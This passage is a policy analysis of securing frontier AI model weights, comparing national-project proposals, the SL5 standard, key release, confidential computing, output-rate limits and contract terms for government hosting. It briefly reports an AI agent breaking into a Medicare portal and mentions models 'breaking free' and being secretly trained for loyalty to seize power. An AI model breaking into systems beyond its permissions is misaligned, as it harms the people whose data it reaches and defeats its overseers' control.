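Supporters often compare a national AI project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, has recommended a version of it for AGI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is also not reassuring about theft, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union despite the wartime secrecy. The Soviet Union then needed years to produce plutonium, whereas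 someone who steals a model's weights and has enough computers can use the model almost immediately.

### Proposals for shared responsibility

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a two- to three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. It aims to have the tools ready without deciding yet who must use them, so that either companies or agencies could adopt them when a model became important enough.

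Under the plan, intelligence agencies would share warnings about foreign spies and speed up clearances for key company staff. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and the logins of real employees. Few companies could buy a test like that. Nevo argues that companies won't pay for enough security on their own, partly because a company that spends heavily on it falls behind its competitors. Another reason is that a foreign state could plant a back door for use in a future war without affecting the company's profits in peacetime.

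Under the plan, the government would advise companies that keep their own weights, but it would also own highly secure data centres and run them with companies, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. The first would be small prototypes that can run finished models but not train new ones. They could serve government customers and, in an emergency, take in a model whose developer discovered after training that it was too dangerous to keep elsewhere. Full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

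Nevo says no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If so, moving the weights to a government site today would not solve the problem Aschenbrenner raises.

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) leaves AI development to private companies but calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. These must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead work on new technical standards for these centres, and agencies would make more use of classified computing. The plan sets no deadline or budget for these measures.

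A separate item tells agencies to work with leading developers on protecting their systems from hackers and insiders. Together, the two items would probably produce extra copies at unusually secure sites while the developers kept and improved the protection of their own copies. If both worked, the total risk of theft could fall despite the extra copies. For example, if the developer's chance of theft fell from 10 to 5 percent and a new copy elsewhere had a 2 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one copy would be 6.9 percent.

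Several recent proposals also focus on protecting the companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for unreleased models. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to put CISA in charge of helping to protect models and data centres. The industry would then get access to federal services and tools.

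### A bigger target and more concentrated power

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI efforts. Forethought calls it a rough note and expresses little confidence in its conclusions.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help to defend them. But rivals would have a stronger reason to attack it, and might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that it is unclear whether theft would become less likely.

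The effect might well differ between attackers. Suppose five companies have similar models (all figures here are invented). A criminal group has a 4 percent chance of stealing from each company, and so about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one model. A leading state has a 30 percent chance at each, or about 83 percent overall. Merging the companies might cut the criminals' chance to 1 percent. But if the state responded by trying much harder, its chance might still be 80 percent, and it would get a better model than any of the five. Forethought likewise expects a merger to do more to keep AI from weaker groups than from China.

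Forethought's main objection to a merger is that too few people would control the technology. No competing company would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would be closely tied to the government. A small group could more easily keep the best models for itself or secretly train them to be loyal to it, and might use them to seize power. The project could be designed with checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good.

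*AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of centralizing AI, grants that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control more firmly, arguing that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central management.

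These objections apply much less to a government site that holds one extra copy of one model, because the competing companies would remain. Officials could still misuse that copy.

### Which evidence could settle the dispute

The two sides mostly agree that companies can't stop a leading state from stealing weights by themselves. They disagree about whether the government has to hold the weights to help protect them. Some government powers can clearly be used at private sites. Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for screening staff, and the power plants it regulates are mostly not federal property. Guards, counter-intelligence and NSA tests could probably also protect a company's data centre. This weakens the case for moving the weights to government sites but doesn't refute it, because a company with millions of users still needs connections that an isolated government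 site can avoid.

The record of classified networks is the best evidence about how safe a national project would be. It supports Aschenbrenner on remote attacks, because isolation seems to have stopped several, but it supports him much less on insiders. Audits of ordinary civilian agencies are weak evidence about a purpose-built project.

There is almost no direct evidence about how much harder China would try to steal from a national project. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China commission that the Chinese leadership now appeared to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, along with buying data from brokers and intercepting it in transit. This suggests that the motive already exists, but it doesn't show how much more China would spend if the United States announced a single project.

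The size of the slowdown from tighter security is also uncertain. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt one company but would be worthwhile for the country if it stopped rivals from stealing everything. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to keep out state attackers would greatly slow research, including safety research. A site that only runs finished models would avoid most of this slowdown.

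The DOGE case is evidence that officials can get past safeguards on government systems, and the dispute over Anthropic's usage policy is evidence that a company can refuse an official demand. But the June order shows that the government can shut off a model whose weights it doesn't hold. Keeping the weights at a company therefore protects better against secret misuse by officials than against government control in general.

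### What the US government did in 2026

The federal government moved towards working more closely with companies, with no public sign of a single national project. According to Mills, the June executive order that put the NSA in charge of testing models for hacking skills also ruled out compulsory licences for AI development. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a memo from the same month directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, and told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies.

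Also in June, Trump said he was open to making the public a partner in AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A government financial stake wouldn't in itself move any weights to a government site.

The status of the Action Plan's high-security data centres is less clear. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army is going ahead with new data centres after receiving 200 proposals from industry on these and other projects. But a military data centre doesn't necessarily meet the plan's security goal, and it is unclear whether the promised standards exist.

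*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was developing undisclosed safety measures with AI companies, and that members of Congress criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". On 29 September the administration announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

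Two weeks later, the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that this left unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

Some members of Congress want compulsory testing. On 18 September Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA "full access" to powerful models before release, Mills reported. As with the voluntary programme, this would create new copies of the weights only if the NSA received them instead of testing the models on the developers' own servers.

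Gottheimer also proposed the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 on government systems. Agencies that wanted to run a model on their own machines would have to choose an open-weight model from another country or ask a developer for a copy of closed weights, which they would have to protect.

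## What safeguards should be in place before weights go to a government site?

A government site should be able to run a model without letting anyone there, including administrators, read the weights. It should also have a tested hardware limit on outgoing data, and a contract that lets outsiders inspect the site and stop the model. Companies already sell most of the technology for this. Its main weakness is that it doesn't reliably stop someone who can open up the machines, as the host can at a government-owned site.

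### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public list of requirements is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force wrote it with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and an author listed only as "Guy". They drew on a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists.

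The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning it keeps the wording of NIST's controls and adds instructions for one kind of system. For example, one SP 800-53 control requires organisations to prevent exfiltration, and the overlay adds that hardware must cap the data leaving the area where the weights are. An agency that already follows SP 800-53 can therefore see what it would have to change. The overlay covers 43 controls in 10 families, and almost half of them deal with communications or suppliers.

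The first version deliberately leaves out many necessary measures because it covers only those that take years to prepare. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret data. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a developer will be able to choose SL5 and have it working within six months.

Preparing the buildings, chips and staff takes the longest. The rooms follow the rules for SCIFs, so they have no windows or wireless devices. The racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Chipmakers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, so it is too late to request them once the chip is on sale.

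Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, the organisation also interviews staff and their referees, and staff must give notice of travel. SenL-5 adds intensive monitoring and restrictions after staff leave. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

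A government has a head start here because it already has SCIFs and can investigate its staff more thoroughly than a company can. The SL5 draft expresses doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. But it is written mainly for developers whose models are close to automating AI research, and it has no separate rules for a government that hosts someone else's model. The weights have to stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building with no direct network link to any other enclave. This creates one of the hardest problems for developers, because it may make it impossible to train a model across several sites, but it hardly matters to a site that only runs a finished model.

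### Official guidance in 2026

NIST is writing its own overlays, but they are much less advanced. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned uses, including language models, AI agents and security controls for developers. NIST announced the project with a concept paper in August 2025, but by October 2026 the project's page offered only one overlay outline, for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. NIST had renamed the page because the September executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

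A separate NIST draft addresses the problem more directly. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) wrote in July that AI data centres still lacked established security standards, a year after the AI Action Plan called for them. They described a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to hide their data, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to defend its machines against both. The draft covers only the computers and leaves the building, suppliers and staff to later work. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree.

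More standards are on the way. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop included the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from NIST's own AI centre. The European standards body ETSI has set requirements for AI computing platforms, including a ban on remote logins to the most powerful administrator accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

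Experts disagree about whether to add controls to an ordinary data centre or design a special one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven baseline such as NIST's and adding an overlay. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside" and preferred a custom design with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site.

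RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a special-purpose site of this kind, which would run finished models at SL5. Data would cross its internal boundaries through diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that critical parts do only what they should. RAND says anyone could build such a site today with proven technology, but its next step is detailed design and prototypes, so this is a claim about feasibility. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

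The special design seems better for a government that wants to host a closed frontier model, because the site has a single purpose and doesn't need the flexibility that makes ordinary data centres hard to defend. An overlay is more realistic for agencies that have to use an existing building.

### Delivering the files and releasing the key

The developer should encrypt the weights before they leave its premises and send the key separately, so that someone who steals the drive in transit can't read the weights without the key. The technique is old and reliable, but it protects only encrypted copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that an insecure backup can defeat the scheme. A thief can also keep the encrypted file in case they get the key later.

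The server then proves that it is genuine and runs approved software before it gets the key, a step called attestation. Its signed report goes to a key server, along with a new public key that belongs to the protected program. The key server encrypts its reply with that public key, so the site's administrators can pass the reply along but can't read it.

The parties also have to agree on what the approved program does. The developer needs to know that it doesn't leak the weights, and the host needs to know that it doesn't leak the prompts, so neither can rely on a program that only the other has built. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party read the source code, compile it separately and check that the results are identical. Someone has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an intruder can start an old version with a known flaw, receive the key because that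 version is still approved, and use the flaw to take the weights.

The key server can be in three places:

- In a cloud account, it is convenient, but a thief who takes over an administrator's account can change the rules and request the key.
- On the developer's own machine, it is safer from that attack, but the site needs a connection to it, which an air-gapped site doesn't have.
- Inside the protected program at the site, it never has to send the key anywhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this.

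The third option has a political drawback. If the key never leaves the site, the model can start without an outside body's agreement, which removes one obstacle for officials who want to override the safeguards. A possible compromise is to keep the key inside the program but let the program use it only with a recent approval signed by an outside body. An approval is a tiny file, so a courier could carry it into an air-gapped site on a disc. This would need careful testing, because key servers inside protected programs are already difficult to build.

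Attestation is the least reliable step. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by attaching a device between a server's processor and its memory. Some of these keys sign attestations, and an attacker could use them to run AI work on Nvidia chips without the protections. In the worst case, a key server would accept an unprotected machine as genuine and send it the key. Intel (2025) responded that its technology was not meant to stop such physical attacks.

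A government host can attach a device to a memory slot, which a remote hacker can't do. Guards, tamper-evident seals and cameras that report to an outside body would make a physical attack harder to hide.

### While the model is running

Confidential computing protects the weights after the server has unlocked them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it encrypts the links between the main processor and the AI chips and between the AI chips themselves, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

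The weights are not encrypted inside the AI chip's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the chip has to read them for every calculation, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. The chip relies on access rules to keep other programs out, so a flaw in those rules could expose the weights. Guo and Tomlinson add that a chip may keep traces of one user's data after a job ends if nobody clears its memory properly. A site can avoid leaking data this way by never sharing the model's chips with other work.

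The technology has advanced a lot since RAND's experts called it unready in 2024. Cloud companies sell it, and it slows most language-model requests on Nvidia's older Hopper chips by less than 7 percent, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). But it falls short of SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their isolation, whereas SL5 requires the AI chip to protect itself even if the rest of the server is compromised. No current product prevents an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

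Users should reach the model only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. Commercial AI services already work this way, so the method is mature. The interface doesn't stop distillation, in which someone collects a very large number of answers and uses them to train a cheaper imitation. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging every request and response to detect distillation. On a classified site, the logs would contain secrets, so an official with a security clearance would have to read them on the developer's behalf.

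A hardware limit on outgoing data is the last defence if all of these fail. One-way links and slow cables are simple and proven, but there is no agreed figure for the limit, and the SL5 draft does not set one. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives the example of a limit of 5 kilobits per second, at which copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. A 2-terabyte model would take about a century.

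The same limit would let out about 100 words of plain text a second, enough for roughly two dozen people reading at normal speed. The SL5 draft suggests saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If a model writes nine words of reasoning for each word of its answer, removing the reasoning allows ten times as many users. Anyone checking the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would then have to do so inside the enclave.

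Besides missing stolen drives and small fine-tuning files, the limit can't tell a secret from an ordinary answer of the same length.

### Deleting the copy

When the contract ends, the site should destroy the key first, because that makes every encrypted copy unreadable. It should then wipe the chips' memory, destroy the drives and remove the program from the approved list. These steps are routine, but they can't rule out an earlier unencrypted copy. The developer can be reasonably confident that no readable copy remains only if the weights were never readable outside the protected hardware.

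### Contract and oversight terms

A contract for hosting weights should go further than SP 800-53, which tells organisations to put security requirements, responsibilities and acceptance tests into their purchase contracts and to pass the requirements on to subcontractors.

It should name every person who can administer the system, along with their employer and the country they work from. It should also say who may give these administrators instructions, including support engineers and AI agents, since a list of cleared names wouldn't have exposed Microsoft's use of engineers in China. The host should need the developer's agreement to add anyone, and the same rule should apply to the host's suppliers.

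Neither the host nor a vendor hoping to make a sale should pay for the testing. The developer would be a better choice if it can afford to lose the deal. Otherwise, Congress could fund a technical body to run the tests and send the results to every party at the same time. SP 800-53 requires organisations to test whether data can get out but lets them choose how often, and the SL5 draft doesn't set a frequency either. A contract might reasonably require testers to try to steal a dummy model twice a year and after every major change.

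The host and the developer should each have a deadline for reporting incidents to the other. The host might have one hour to report suspected access to the weights or the key, and the developer might have one hour to report a flaw in its model or a theft of its own copy. One hour is realistic, given that FedRAMP's shortest deadline is 15 minutes. The first report should go out before the investigation is finished, to named people at a tested address. OpenAI did neither after its agent broke into the Medicare portal. At a classified site, the developer would need cleared staff on call to receive the report.

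The right to audit has to survive a new minister, a new administration or a lawsuit. Writing it into the contract helps, but US agencies can usually end a contract for convenience, and GAO, despite its legal right to records, didn't get the ones it wanted from DOGE's agencies. A technical link between audits and access to the model would be stronger. The outside body could grant approval for only 30 days at a time and renew it only after auditors confirmed that they had received complete logs. An agency that shut out the auditors would then lose the model within a month.

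The power to suspend the model is the hardest term to agree on. A developer wants to be able to stop the model if the site becomes unsafe, while a defence ministry can't accept a supplier that might switch off its tools in a crisis. The contract could let the developer request a suspension only for listed reasons, such as a failed theft test or unapproved software, and leave the decision to the outside body. The government could stop the model at any time, and it should keep another ready so that a suspension doesn't halt its work.

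### The cost in speed and usefulness

The computing overhead is modest. At 7 percent, a site that needed 100 servers would need seven or eight more. Staff cost more, because keeping two custodians in the protected area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness.

Users would mostly notice how inflexible the system was. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in the enclave, and every program has to be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. An engineer who could fix a fault in ten minutes on an ordinary server might have to wait days. Agents would be affected most, because they work by running new code and fetching data. The draft proposes running that code on separate machines outside the enclave, which helps, but everything the agent writes still has to pass through the enclave's limited-bandwidth link.

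The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that operators may hesitate to shut down expensive machines to contain an intruder. A site that runs one finished model is easier to monitor because staff can concentrate on the few places where data leaves.

These costs are justified for a closed frontier model whose theft could do billions of dollars of damage, but they make little sense for an open-weight model that sorts letters. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, recommends phasing in a standard, starting with a baseline of current best practices. That approach would suit agencies with less valuable models, as long as they understood that the baseline would not protect against a foreign intelligence service.

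### The risk of paperwork

A written standard can become a set of documents that people sign without checking, as FedRAMP's handling of GCC High showed. The SL5 draft could fail in the same way. It lets an organisation's own security chief certify its buildings, though it lists the value of such self-certification as an open question. It also leaves the limit on outgoing data blank, so a site could set one too high to protect anything and still truthfully report that it had a limit.

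It is also unclear who would check that a government follows security standards. RAND has outlined four ways to make sure that AI developers do: enforcement by the government, a government programme that approves developers for federal use, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with government help. All four are aimed at companies, and if the government hosts the weights, the first two would have it checking itself.

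The best protection is to require test results that no one can fake on paper. Some of the draft's controls already do this. For instance, before accepting a delivery of AI chips, an organisation must test a sample to see whether the server can read the protected memory and whether the chips reject unsigned software. The dummy-file test checks the whole site in the same way. A developer should release the real weights only after the site passes, and should not accept a certificate without test results as evidence.

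The table pairs each safeguard with a failure from the public record. The last column is a judgement about whether the safeguard would have worked at a site with model weights.

| Safeguard | Type of failure | Example | Would it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted delivery and storage | An outsider with a copy leaks it | Mistral's customer, 2024 | Yes, if the customer's staff never had the key |
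| Attestation before key release | Tampered software | SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Partly; reviewers could approve a bad update |
| Confidential computing | Administrators can read everything | Snowden, 2013 | Yes for weights, barring a physical attack |
| Answers-only interface | Users receive the files themselves | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Yes, though outside researchers could have studied less |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Slow copying that nobody notices | OPM, 2014–15 | Yes for a large model, no for a small adaptation |
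| Deletion | Old files stay available for years | CIA hacking tools, 2016 | Only for files already out of use |
| Named administrators and locations | Unseen people give the instructions | Microsoft's digital escorts | Yes, if someone checked the list |
| Independent testing | The company pays its own assessor | GCC High | Probably, if a failure blocked the launch |
| Incident deadlines | Late warning | Medicare portal, 2026 | Only after OpenAI had found the break-in |
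| Audit rights tied to the key | Agencies withhold records | GAO's audit of DOGE | Probably, unless officials seized the hardware |
| Power to suspend | A system stays on despite warnings | OPM, before its breach | Yes, if the outside body had acted |
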